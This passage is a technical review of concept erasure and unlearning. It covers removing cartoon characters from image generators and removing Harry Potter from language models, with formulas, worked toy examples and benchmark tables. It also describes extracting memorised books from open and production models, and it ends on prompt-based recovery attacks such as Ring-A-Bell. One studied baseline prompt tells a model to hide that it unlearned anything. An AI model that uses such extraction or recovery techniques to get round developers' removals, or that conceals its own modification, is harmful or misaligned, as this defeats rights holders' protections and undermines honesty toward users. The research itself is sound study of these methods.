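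$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

A formula gives the best $W$ in a single calculation. Let $S_E$ be the sum of the matrices $c\,c^T$ over the erased concepts, and $S_P$ the same sum over the preserved ones. Then

$$W = \left(W^{\text{old}} S_P + \sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^T\right)\left(S_E + S_P\right)^{-1}$$

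The edit takes less than a minute.

A toy version with three dimensions shows what the edit does to a description. Let the name "Mario" be (1, 0, 0) and a plain plumber be (0, 1, 0), and let the third axis stand for a moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. The old matrix leaves every vector as it is. The developer maps the name to the plain plumber and preserves the second and third axes. The second bracket is then the identity matrix, and the formula gives

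$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns the name, (1, 0, 0), into (0, 1, 0), as intended. A description of Mario that doesn't name him but overlaps with his name might have the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), which the matrix turns into (0, 0.6, 0.8). The part that overlapped with the name now represents a plain plumber, but the part for the moustache, cap and overalls is unchanged. The layers that turn those features into a picture haven't changed either, so if 0.8 of the outfit is enough to draw Mario, the description still produces a picture of him.

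Real token vectors have hundreds of dimensions and rarely separate so neatly. Some newer methods still keep the leftover part on purpose. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts from each training prompt whatever points in the target's direction, then trains small add-on layers so that the picture matches the rest. In the toy example, subtracting the name from (0.6, 0, 0.8) leaves (0, 0, 0.8), which represents only the outfit. This makes sense for a prompt about Mario on a beach, where the developer wants to keep the beach, but it is much less helpful when the rest of the prompt describes Mario.

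### MACE: one small correction per concept

Information about a character can also spread from its name to the words around it. In "Mario riding a bicycle", the text encoder mixes information about Mario into the vectors for "riding" and "bicycle". Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *MACE* with a prompt for a puppy. When they replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

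MACE (mass concept erasure) therefore starts with the words around the character's name. It uses nearly the same formula as UCE, but it maps "riding" in "Mario riding a bicycle" to "riding" in a sentence about a generic figure. This step leaves the vector for "Mario" unchanged.

The second stage deals with the name itself. The model draws eight pictures of the target, and a separate program marks the area that the target occupies in each. Training then reduces the attention between the name's tokens and that area:

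$$\min \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{l} \lVert A^i_{t,l} \odot M \rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of tokens in the name, $A^i_{t,l}$ is the attention map for token $i$ in layer $l$ at step $t$, and $M$ keeps only the marked area. Training learns a low-rank correction (LoRA), the product of two thin matrices, rather than altering the full weight matrices. A full correction to a 768-by-320 matrix would need 245,760 numbers, but a rank-1 correction needs 1,088. Each concept gets its own correction, which takes 50 training steps.

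MACE also concentrates its training on the later steps of drawing. In the early steps, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker is a vague outline that could become anybody, and his identity appears later. Focusing on the later steps is meant to avoid damaging the model's portraits of other people named Paul.

In the last stage, another closed-form calculation merges the separate corrections into one set of weights. To compare MACE with earlier methods, the researchers erased ten everyday objects, such as airplanes and cats, one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier then measured how often each kind of object was still recognisable:

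| Method | Erased object | Synonyms of it | Nine other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| ESD-x | 26.9% | 31.6% | 97.3% |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% |
| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |

ESD-u handled synonyms much better than ESD-x, but at a cost of about 12 points on objects that it was supposed to leave alone.

### Gradient ascent and task vectors

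Gradient ascent changes an image generator's weights to increase its error at predicting the noise in pictures of the target character. This makes the model less likely to produce such pictures, whatever the prompt.

Task vectors take a longer route to the same goal. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first fine-tune the model to draw the target more. They record how far each weight moved and then move the original weights the opposite way:

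$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \alpha\,\tau$$

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting that change from the original weight at $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.47. A larger $\alpha$ erases more of the target but also more of everything else. The researchers choose $\alpha$ without relying on the target's name. They search for a varied set of input vectors that make the original model draw the target, then use them to judge how strong the edit must be.

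Lu, Kriplani and colleagues compared these methods on ten objects and three art styles. ESD, UCE, gradient ascent and task vectors all brought recognition of the erased concept below 5% with ordinary prompts. They differed far more in their effect on unrelated concepts. A classifier recognised those 75% of the time after UCE, about 71% after either form of ESD, 60% after task vectors and 52% after gradient ascent.

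The two methods that did the most damage were also among the hardest to undo. They tended to produce the same substitute for the erased concept each time, whereas ESD produced varied ones. Lu and colleagues interpret a consistent substitute as a sign of destruction, because a model that still follows the prompt but can no longer draw the target should draw whatever is closest to it. They add that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes.

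### Erasing characters from newer generators

Many recent generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should move toward a finished one. Existing erasure methods are easy to adapt to this change. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD's loss that uses these predictions instead of noise predictions and adds a penalty on attention to the target's name. *Mosaic* (2026) adapts MACE in a similar way.

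The bigger obstacle is the architecture. FLUX, a generator with 12 billion weights, has no separate cross-attention layers for a method like UCE to edit, as Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, point out. Their own method doesn't depend on them. It also ignores the intermediate steps and looks only at the finished picture:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_\theta(x_T, c) - F_{\theta^*}(x_T, \varnothing) \rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_\theta(x_T, n) - F_{\theta^*}(x_T, n) \rVert^2$$

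$F$ stands for the whole drawing process, which starts from noise $x_T$. The first term trains the new model to respond to "Batman" as the original would respond to an empty prompt. The second keeps the new model's pictures for neutral prompts $n$ close to the original's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training determines which neurons to switch off, rather than adjusting weights.

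Zhang and colleagues tested the new method on Hulk, Superman, Wolverine, Captain America and Batman. A model that reads images recognised the characters in all the pictures from the original FLUX and in 10% after erasure. It still recognised them in 81% after ESD, perhaps because ESD was designed for a different kind of network. Concept ablation, a method from 2023, lowered the figure to 11% but made the model's other pictures much worse. Their FID, a measure of how far a set of images departs from a reference set, rose from 40.4 to 96.5 with concept ablation and to 44.4 with the new method.

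One picture in ten is still a lot for a character that a developer has promised to remove. The test prompts explicitly included the concepts, and the researchers ran adversarial tests only on nudity, so we can infer little from the 10% about whether the removal would stop someone trying to get Batman back.

### Using more than the character's name

An image generator trained to forget a single word may still respond to descriptions of the concept, so one remedy is to train on more than the word. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes Diversified Unlearning, an add-on to existing methods. To erase Barack Obama, a basic method might train the model to treat his name as "a man". The add-on repeats that pairing across many situations written by a language model, such as waving or shaking hands. Using many situations removed too much with methods like UCE,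 which edit attention weights, so for those the researchers instead mix a small amount of related phrases into the name's vector.

They erased Mario with five methods, with and without the add-on, and generated 1,000 images from prompts of varying complexity. Another 1,000 prompts asked for ten other characters, including Batman, Hulk and Mickey Mouse. A model that reads images rated each picture's resemblance to the character from 0 to 4, which the researchers converted to percentages:

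| Method | Resemblance to Mario | With add-on | Resemblance to the ten others | With add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 16.3 | 13.5 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| UCE | 21.8 | 26.6 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| AP | 12.7 | 8.6 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| AGE | 11.0 | 6.0 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| ACE | 0.3 | 1.1 | 89.2 | 91.2 |

(AP, AGE and ACE are newer methods that also fine-tune the model.)

The add-on helped three methods erase Mario, but UCE got worse by 4.8 points, about as much as AP and AGE improved. Pham and colleagues call the differences for UCE and ACE negligible, which is fair only for ACE. The choice of method mattered more than the add-on, since ACE alone erased Mario almost completely and kept the other characters fairly well.

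Prompts that describe Mario without naming him remained a problem. The add-on reduced AP's score on them only from 38.1 to 33.8. One would expect this from the toy example, although AP uses fine-tuning rather than the UCE formula.

The choice of replacement matters as well as the prompts. "Cat" is an obvious substitute for "grumpy cat", but Snoopy has no obvious substitute, and a distant one such as "toy" tends to spoil the rest of the picture. In *Erase but Preserve*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) therefore learn a new substitute for each character, which they call an anchor. (It is unrelated to an indirect anchor, which is a prompt.) The anchor is an invented word whose vector they adjust until its pictures share the character's broad outline but reproduce the character's details poorly.

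When a prompt contains a listed name, the program uses the original model to set the picture's layout, then swaps in the anchor. Li and colleagues tested this on 80 animation characters with 100 prompts for each. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate at which one recognition model identified the characters fell from 66.9% to 6.0%, and the rate for another fell from 64.7% to 4.0%. Using the name as a negative prompt instead left both rates at about 11% and changed the rest of the picture more.

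The swap doesn't change the generator's weights, so this is suppression, and it depends on a list of names. But it lets the developer adjust how much the output resembles the character, by using a vector anywhere between the anchor and the original. This is useful when it is unclear how much resemblance the law allows. Minnie Mouse became recognisable with only a small share of her original vector, while Stitch needed much more.

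Li and colleagues also tried the anchors as replacements in methods that do change the weights. They worked better than the earlier replacements in two methods and worse in a third. Recognition fell from 36.0% to 13.6% for ESD-u and from 9.6% to 7.2% for UCE, but rose from 9.0% to 17.5% for MACE.

The low scores in these studies can't be ranked against each other. Li and colleagues' 6% is a recognition rate across 80 characters on an old model, while Zhang and colleagues' 10% covers five superheroes on a much newer one. The Mario scores measure degrees of resemblance.

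### Damage to similar characters

A method that changes the weights can also damage how the model draws characters other than the one being erased. Suppose (0.6, 0, 0.8) in the toy example is the vector for "Luigi" instead of a description of Mario. The edit turns it into (0, 0.6, 0.8), which removes what it shared with Mario's name and makes Luigi partly a plain plumber.

The developer can add Luigi to the list of preserved concepts and run the formula again. This gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.8) for Luigi, which undoes half of the damage, but Mario's name now becomes (0.18, 0.82, 0) instead of (0, 1, 0), so Mario is no longer fully erased. No matrix can fully erase Mario and fully preserve Luigi, because the two names overlap and the network processes them with the same weights.

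The table of Mario scores shows this trade-off in a real model. UCE kept the ten other characters almost intact, with a score of 94.8, but erased the least of Mario. ESD, AP and AGE erased more of him but lowered the other characters' scores to between 71 and 74. ACE did well at both erasing Mario and preserving the others, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But Batman, Hulk and Mickey Mouse look nothing like Mario, so a test with Luigi or Wario would probably show more damage.

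*All but One* (2023) already described ESD as prone to disrupting unrelated concepts, and found that methods that replace the target with a broader concept also affect nearby concepts. *CRCE* (2025) attributes ESD's side effects to a loss that covers only the target and ignores related concepts. AGE, from *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), automatically searches for the replacement that does the least harm to other concepts, but it had the lowest score for the other characters in the Mario test.

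Li and colleagues' swap avoids this kind of damage because the original model handles a prompt for Luigi unless his name is also on the list.

### Erasing many characters at once

A studio will probably want more than one character removed, and the edits can interfere with each other because they change the same weights. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested UCE on a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. The quality of the model's general pictures changed little after 100 erasures, with an FID of 15.1 compared with 14.5 for the original. After 500, the FID rose to 72.4, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

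The number of artists the formula had to preserve also changed in that experiment, from 900 when 100 were erased to 500 when 500 were erased. The size of the preserved list seems to matter a great deal. When Lu, Wang and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists and preserve only 100 others, the FID was already 77.7.

A test of MACE on 100 celebrities shows why merging the edits is difficult. Before erasure, a detector recognised 96.5% of the pictures of these people and 93.9% of the pictures of 100 others. Averaging the 100 corrections cut recognition of the targets to 0.1%, but it also cut recognition of the others to 32.2%. With MACE's closed-form merger, 61.8% of the others and 18.7% of the targets were recognisable. When training also focused on the later steps, those figures were 84.6% and 4.3%. ESD failed differently, often drawing something other than a face when asked for an erased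 celebrity.

Erasing even ten people at once can damage a model's ability to draw others. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues erased ten celebrities together, then measured how closely the model's images of 15 other celebrities resembled them. After UCE, the score was 31.4, far below the 94.8 for other characters after the removal of Mario alone. Some of that gap may reflect differences between people and cartoon characters rather than the number of edits. ACE again preserved the others better, at 76.7, but the erased celebrities still scored 29.5.

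In practice, removal requests also arrive one after another. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026), repeated closed-form edits accumulate and distort the model. Kumar and colleagues instead replace the single layer that carries text into the image network with a trained copy whose internal features are easier to tell apart, and redirect the features that belong to each unwanted concept. This method kept working over successive removals on recent models, including FLUX. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists another method, EMCID, that scales to more than 1,000 edits. However, Kumar and colleagues tested art styles and objects, which resemble one another less closely than the members of a cartoon family do. Li and colleagues removed several cartoon characters from the same picture,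 but they show only sample images and don't measure how performance changes as more characters are removed.

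## How a language model is trained to forget a fictional world

A language model can show knowledge of a character in many more ways than an image generator, which shows that it has learned Mario by drawing him. It can recite a paragraph from a Harry Potter book, name Harry's best friends or complete "the scar on his" with "forehead". In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to remove all of these abilities at once. As far as they knew, nobody had published an effective unlearning technique for generative language models before.

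The experiment used Llama-2-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion weights that anyone can download. The unlearning took one or two hours of GPU time, compared with more than 184,000 for Meta's original training.

### Why reversing the loss fails

Gradient ascent, the obvious approach, would train the model to do worse at predicting the novels, but it would also damage the model's general English. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of Harry walking up to somebody and saying "Hello. My name is", where the next word is "Harry". Predicting that word takes no knowledge of the novels, because his name is already in the sentence. Penalising it would mostly damage the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is". Ordinary English is also enough to predict most other words in a novel.

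The other example is "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Suppose it gives them 60% and 39%, with 1% for everything else. If training pushes "Ron" down to 10% and keeps the others in the same proportion, "Hermione" rises to about 88%, so the model has only replaced one correct answer with another.

Gradient ascent is also slow to start. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit $v$, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For a token with probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and it changes with the token's logit at the rate

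$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial v} = -(1-p)$$

Gradient ascent pushes most weakly where the model is most certain, and hardest on words that are already unlikely. When the model gives a word a probability of 0.99, the push on its logit is only 0.01, compared with 0.99 when the probability is 0.01. The loss also has no upper limit, so training never reaches a natural stopping point.

### Finding what an ignorant model would write

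Eldan and Russinovich wanted to give the model something else to predict, so for each word in the novels, they estimated what a model that had never trained on the novels would have predicted in its place. They call this the generic prediction.

One way to estimate it is to do the opposite of unlearning. They trained a copy of the model further on the novels, together with made-up discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This reinforced model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt suggests Harry Potter. If the extra training raises a word's logit, the word probably has something to do with the novels, so the formula subtracts the rise several times over:

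$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

Here $v_{\text{baseline}}$ comes from the original model. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so only increases count, and the researchers set $\alpha$ to 5.

The formula has little effect when the original model already gives "Ron" a probability near 1, because further training barely raises the word's logit and leaves little to subtract. It can also backfire when the reinforced model has learned the plot better. Suppose Harry sets off to find Hermione, but the original model's top prediction is "Ron". The extra training raises the logit for "Hermione" and lowers the one for "Ron", so the formula penalises only "Hermione".

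The other way to estimate the generic prediction is to rename the characters, places and other things specific to the novels. GPT-4 read random passages, listed expressions distinctive to the novels and suggested an ordinary replacement for each. (Eldan and Russinovich call these expressions anchor terms, but they are unrelated to indirect anchors.) "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The dictionary had about 1,500 entries. The original model then predicts each next word of the renamed text, and those predictions become the training targets for the original text. The aim is to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", so making the model treat "Harry" as another word for "Jon" wouldn't be enough.

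Renaming can teach the model that people give the wrong name when they introduce themselves. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", for example, the target for the last word would be "Jon". To prevent this, once a term had appeared, the researchers left its later appearances out of the loss and lowered the logits of its replacements.

In the final procedure, the renamed text supplies $v_{\text{baseline}}$, while the reinforced model reads the text with its real names. To see why the combination helps, take the sentence "Harry Potter studies ___" and suppose the dictionary turns "Harry Potter" into "Jon". Earlier lines mention spells, so "magic" is a reasonable guess even for Jon. The logits below are invented:

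| Next word | Original model, "Harry Potter studies" | Reinforced model, "Harry Potter studies" | Original model, "Jon studies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 9.0 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| law | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Subtraction alone lowers "magic" to 9.0 − 5 × 0.2 = 8.0 and leaves "law" at 4.2, so "magic" still scores higher. With renaming alone, "magic" scores 5.0 and "law" 4.5. Using both lowers "magic" to 5.0 − 5 × 4.2 = −16 and leaves "law" at 4.5. The training label is therefore "law", and the model learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" with that word.

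The combined formula closely resembles ESD's target for image generators, with the renamed sentence in place of the empty prompt.

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning on the novels with these labels. In the real model, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero over 120 steps, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%.

### The Familiarity score

To measure what remained, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 write 300 prompts, each based on a random passage from the novels. A reader who knows the story should be able to complete them. GPT-4 then graded the model's completions. A detail unique to the novels earned five points, and a typical theme such as wizards earned one if the prompt didn't hint at it. Lucky guesses and unrelated answers earned nothing. Eldan and Russinovich found GPT-4 unreliable as a grader, so they also checked the final model's completions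 by hand.

A companion score uses 30 prompts and adds up the probability of next words that are specific to the novels. Both scores fell quickly:

| | Before | 20 steps | 60 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ARC-challenge (science questions) | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
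| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.666 | 0.657 |

Accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The unlearned model continued "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon", and its output described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director.

The paper doesn't explain how the points become a score. If the score is an average over the 300 prompts, 0.290 corresponds to about 87 points, and a model could earn that many with just 17 or 18 completions that contain unique details. That is surprisingly few for a model that hadn't yet forgotten anything, and it would mean that most of the prompts were too subtle to show much about whether a model remembered the fictional world.

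The researchers tested each half of the method separately to see whether both were necessary. The reinforced model alone had little effect, and none on prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". Renaming alone could match the final Familiarity score, but it lowered other benchmark scores more than the combined method did, to 0.54 on HellaSwag and 0.61 on WinoGrande.

The researchers also found a few leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model still listed Hogwarts, though it placed the school in an invented series called "Harry Hex". It also still answered "Mudblood" when given a sentence to complete about the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich describe the leaks as information one could learn from Wikipedia, and suspect the leaks survived because the forget set didn't cover merchandise or theme parks. They published the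 model so that others could look for more leaks, and Alkhatib and colleagues later got it to produce the word "Quaffle" without naming the series.

### Why other subjects may be harder

Eldan and Russinovich warn that Harry Potter may have been a favourable case. The novels are full of invented names and odd expressions that the method can replace. Non-fiction has fewer of these, and much of its content is ideas. The researchers say they are uncertain whether their technique would work on it.

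Replacing terms is harder in a textbook than in fiction. If a program replaces "Quidditch" with "Skyball", the passage is still a sensible story about a game. But replacing "sodium" with "copper" in "sodium reacts violently with water" makes the sentence false. If the program uses "a metal" instead, the model may still predict the right continuation from ordinary knowledge of chemistry.

GPT-4 already had knowledge of the novels, which probably helped it identify their distinctive terms. The researchers report that they still found useful terms in early tests without such knowledge, and suggest that counting unusual phrases could find others. This might work for an obscure novel but would be less useful for a subject that shares its vocabulary with related subjects.

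Even with fiction, the method can remove more than intended. Eldan and Russinovich point out that a model may also forget the Wikipedia article about the novels. They assume that a developer could restore this knowledge with further training on related text, but they didn't test it.

### Gradient ascent on the same text

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, did use gradient ascent on Harry Potter, with additions to limit the damage. They first fine-tuned three models on the opening novel to make sure the text was there to remove. Each unlearning step then combines three losses:

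$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{forget}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{random}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{normal}}$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ is the usual loss on the novel with its sign reversed. $L_{\text{random}}$ trains the model to continue passages from the novel with unrelated text. $L_{\text{normal}}$ keeps the model's predictions for other books close to those of the original model. The settings $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ control the weight of each term.

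The choice of other books matters because, as Yao and colleagues found, the model can learn to react to the format instead of forgetting the content if the text to forget and the text to keep have different formats. They also found that they had to keep training well after the loss had become abnormally high.

The researchers tested each model by giving it a 200-character excerpt from the novel and comparing its continuation with the original text. Before unlearning, 81% of attempts on Llama-2-7B leaked text. Gradient ascent with $L_{\text{normal}}$ reduced this to 0%, and adding $L_{\text{random}}$ gave 1%. The results were the same for passages of the novel held out of the unlearning. The quality of the model's continuations of other books hardly changed.

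However, the answers to prompts from the novel were mostly one repeated character. The share of distinct tokens in them dropped from about 67% to 0.7%. Yao and colleagues expected this, because they gave the model examples of what to avoid and none of what to write instead. They prefer this repetitive output to invented facts, and criticise Eldan and Russinovich's model for calling Harry Potter an actor.

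That complaint is fair for a chatbot that people rely on for facts. But a string of identical characters makes it obvious that somebody has removed something, and *MUSE* measures this kind of leakage with its privacy score. The leak rate also doesn't show whether a model has lost the novel or has learned to break down whenever a prompt resembles the book.

### Telling the model to pretend

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, used an approach that takes much less computation. They put an instruction in front of every prompt that told the model to answer as if it had never known about the series. The instruction ended, "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything."

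On Llama-2-7B, the instruction cut Familiarity by half, a smaller reduction than 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning achieved. Larger models followed the instruction better. Llama-2-13B with the instruction scored better than Llama-2-7B after the 20 steps of fine-tuning, and GPT-4 with the instruction scored better than every Llama-2 model, including the fine-tuned ones.

The instruction also affected unrelated tasks. Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag fell from 0.577 to 0.189, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among its four options. Its ARC-challenge score rose slightly, so the damage seems to depend on the wording of a test's questions. The same approach didn't change a model's answers about the invented authors in *TOFU* at all.

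Thaker and colleagues argue that instructions can be enough when people reach a model only through a company's service and are curious but don't try to trick the model. If the company has already published the weights, fine-tuning doesn't help either, because the old copies still contain the material.

GPT-4 had clearly not forgotten Harry Potter, yet it did very well on the test, so a low Familiarity score can't show removal.

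### Removing one book after another

Publishers would probably send removal requests at different times. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, using ten out-of-copyright books, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They fine-tuned two models on all ten, then removed one book at a time.

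Their method, Stable Sequential Unlearning, subtracts a task vector for each book in turn, much as the earlier method does for image generators. The fine-tuning that produces each vector also pairs passages with the wrong continuations, and it changes only the weights that matter most for that book. Both additions are meant to keep the model stable, because each removal starts from weights that earlier removals have changed.

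Dou and colleagues continued through all ten books with Llama-3.1-8B but stopped at six with Mistral-7B, because many of the methods they were comparing had collapsed by then. They report that their own method gave the best balance between forgetting and general ability. They also tried general instructions not to produce copyrighted text, which had little effect. Those instructions didn't name a book, unlike the one Thaker and colleagues used for Harry Potter.

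*Investigating the Feasibility of Mitigating Potential Copyright Infringement* (Dou, 2024), a master's thesis on the same method, reaches the more cautious conclusion that the method strikes a good balance only sometimes and is not a complete solution to copyright problems.

Ten unrelated books may also be easier to remove than a series. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers removed several Harry Potter novels in sequence from a Llama-2 model. The novels overlap so much that removing the early ones affected the later removals. With existing methods, the model's general usefulness had dropped sharply by the end. The researchers' new method reduced the damage.

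### Removing only the memorised passages

Copyright protects a novel's wording more clearly than it protects the fact that Ron is Harry's friend, so a developer may not need to remove the whole fictional world. *SUV* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) targets only passages the model has memorised. Its program slides a window along each book, gives the model a short piece of text and checks whether the model's continuation closely matches the book's. Only matching passages go into the forget set.

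For each of these, the model writes a continuation in another genre. Training then makes the new continuation more likely relative to the real one. Like Eldan and Russinovich's labels, this method gives the model something else to write, but needs no dictionary of invented names.

To protect other abilities, the method checks whether an unlearning update $g_p$ works against an update $g_u$ that would help on ordinary text. If it does, the method subtracts the conflicting part:

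$$\tilde{g}_p = g_p - \frac{g_u \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_u \rVert^2}\,g_u \qquad \text{if } g_u \cdot g_p < 0$$

If the update for ordinary text is (1, 0) and the update for unlearning is (−1, 2), the corrected update is (0, 2), which keeps the full change in the direction that matters only for unlearning. A second safeguard discourages large changes to weights that are important for ordinary text.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 500 well-known books in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the real text. The number of passages scoring above 0.5 fell from 1,264 to 23, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 65.4% to 64.6%. The closest remaining match scored 0.86, so the model still reproduced at least one passage nearly intact.

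The older methods worked badly on so much text. After Stable Sequential Unlearning on 50 books, the model scored 24.5% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel, it produced gibberish, and a model trained with gradient ascent produced a row of commas.

Xu and colleagues' own model continued the same opening by calling the Dursleys "perfectly normal, boring people" and mentioning money from "the wizarding world", although the prompt doesn't mention wizards. The model no longer reproduces the original sentence, but it still connects the Dursleys to the book's setting. That may satisfy a copyright owner who objects to copied text, but it would fail under Eldan and Russinovich's Familiarity score.

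### Planning for removal before training

All these methods try to undo training that has already mixed together what the model learned from different sources. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes changing the original training instead. The model has a shared set of neurons that is active for every document and a pool of extra neurons called sinks. Each source, such as an article or a group of books, activates its own small set of sinks.

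A fact that appears in only one source tends to be stored in that source's sinks. The shared neurons also get updates from every other document, which interfere with learning the fact. The sinks get far fewer updates, so they learn it sooner, leaving little error to train the shared neurons on it. To unlearn the source, a developer stops activating its sinks.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on web text grouped into 5,000 topic clusters, with the seven Harry Potter novels as one more source. Unusually for this field, they were also able to train a reference model from scratch on the web text alone. With the Harry Potter sinks turned off, the first model predicted the novels about as poorly as the reference model did. Given the opening sentence about the Dursleys, it continued with text about a city council meeting. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on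 part of the novels, the models learned the rest at about the same rate.

This is stronger evidence of forgetting than a low Familiarity score, because it compares the model with one that never trained on the novels. But the tests only switched the sinks off, so the information was still in the weights, and anyone who could switch the sinks back on could recover it. A developer could set those neurons to zero permanently, though this would somewhat degrade what the model learned from other sources that share them. The developer also has to decide what counts as a source before training begins, so the method can't help with a model that has already been trained, like Llama-2, or with a request that doesn't match the chosen sources. It also wouldn't remove what the model learned about Harry Potter from ordinary web pages, since the reference model trained on those too.

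### How much of a novel a larger model may hold

Most of these experiments used models with about 8 billion weights or fewer. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much text larger models have memorised, testing 14 models on 200 books. Starting at every tenth character of a book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

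As a check, they ran the same test on books that came out after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing passed the threshold. The table gives the share of the first Harry Potter novel that each model can reproduce in such pieces, at three stricter thresholds:

| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
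| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Size can't be the whole explanation, because the two Llama models are almost equally large and both were trained on a collection that contains the novel. A book's fame matters too. Llama 3.1 70B reached only 0.4% at the lowest of these thresholds for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. Cooper and colleagues found that most models had memorised little of most books.

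They then tried to recover the whole Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B. They started with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and fed the model's own output back to it, 50 tokens at a time. The model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, so the program added the next chapter heading. The result was nearly identical to the book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Eldan and Russinovich may therefore have had a much easier task with Llama-2-7B than they would have with a model like this. They also tested a model with 1.3 billion weights, but none with more than 7 billion. They prompted the models for names and plot details, so the Familiarity score might not show whether a model could still reproduce long stretches of the original text.

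Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent this kind of copying either. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers extracted a near-verbatim copy of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is available only through a service.

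## How erased concepts are brought back in image generators

People who use an image generator through a company's website can usually only type prompts, but those who download it can also enter text vectors that match no word, choose the noise it starts from, have it finish a picture that another model started, or train it further. Any of these is a recovery attack if it makes the model produce content that the developer tried to remove. Most erasure methods change how a model responds to certain words, so they tend to fail when an attacker uses other words or none at all.

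### Attacks that use prompts

An attacker can start by describing the character. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether they had erased Mario by asking for a "short stocky Italian plumber" with a red hat, a moustache and blue overalls, in the Mushroom Kingdom and in Nintendo's style. They ran the prompt from 200 random starts. Descriptions like this one still partly worked after AP.

A program can also write the prompts. Ring-A-Bell compares the text encoder's vectors for prompts that contain a concept with its vectors for similar prompts that don't. For Mario, it might subtract the vector for "a man riding a bicycle" from the one for "Mario riding a bicycle". The average difference over many such pairs represents Mario without depending on his name. The program then searches for a string of tokens whose vector contains that difference. It needs a text encoder but not the erased model,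 so an attacker who can only submit prompts to the model can still use it.

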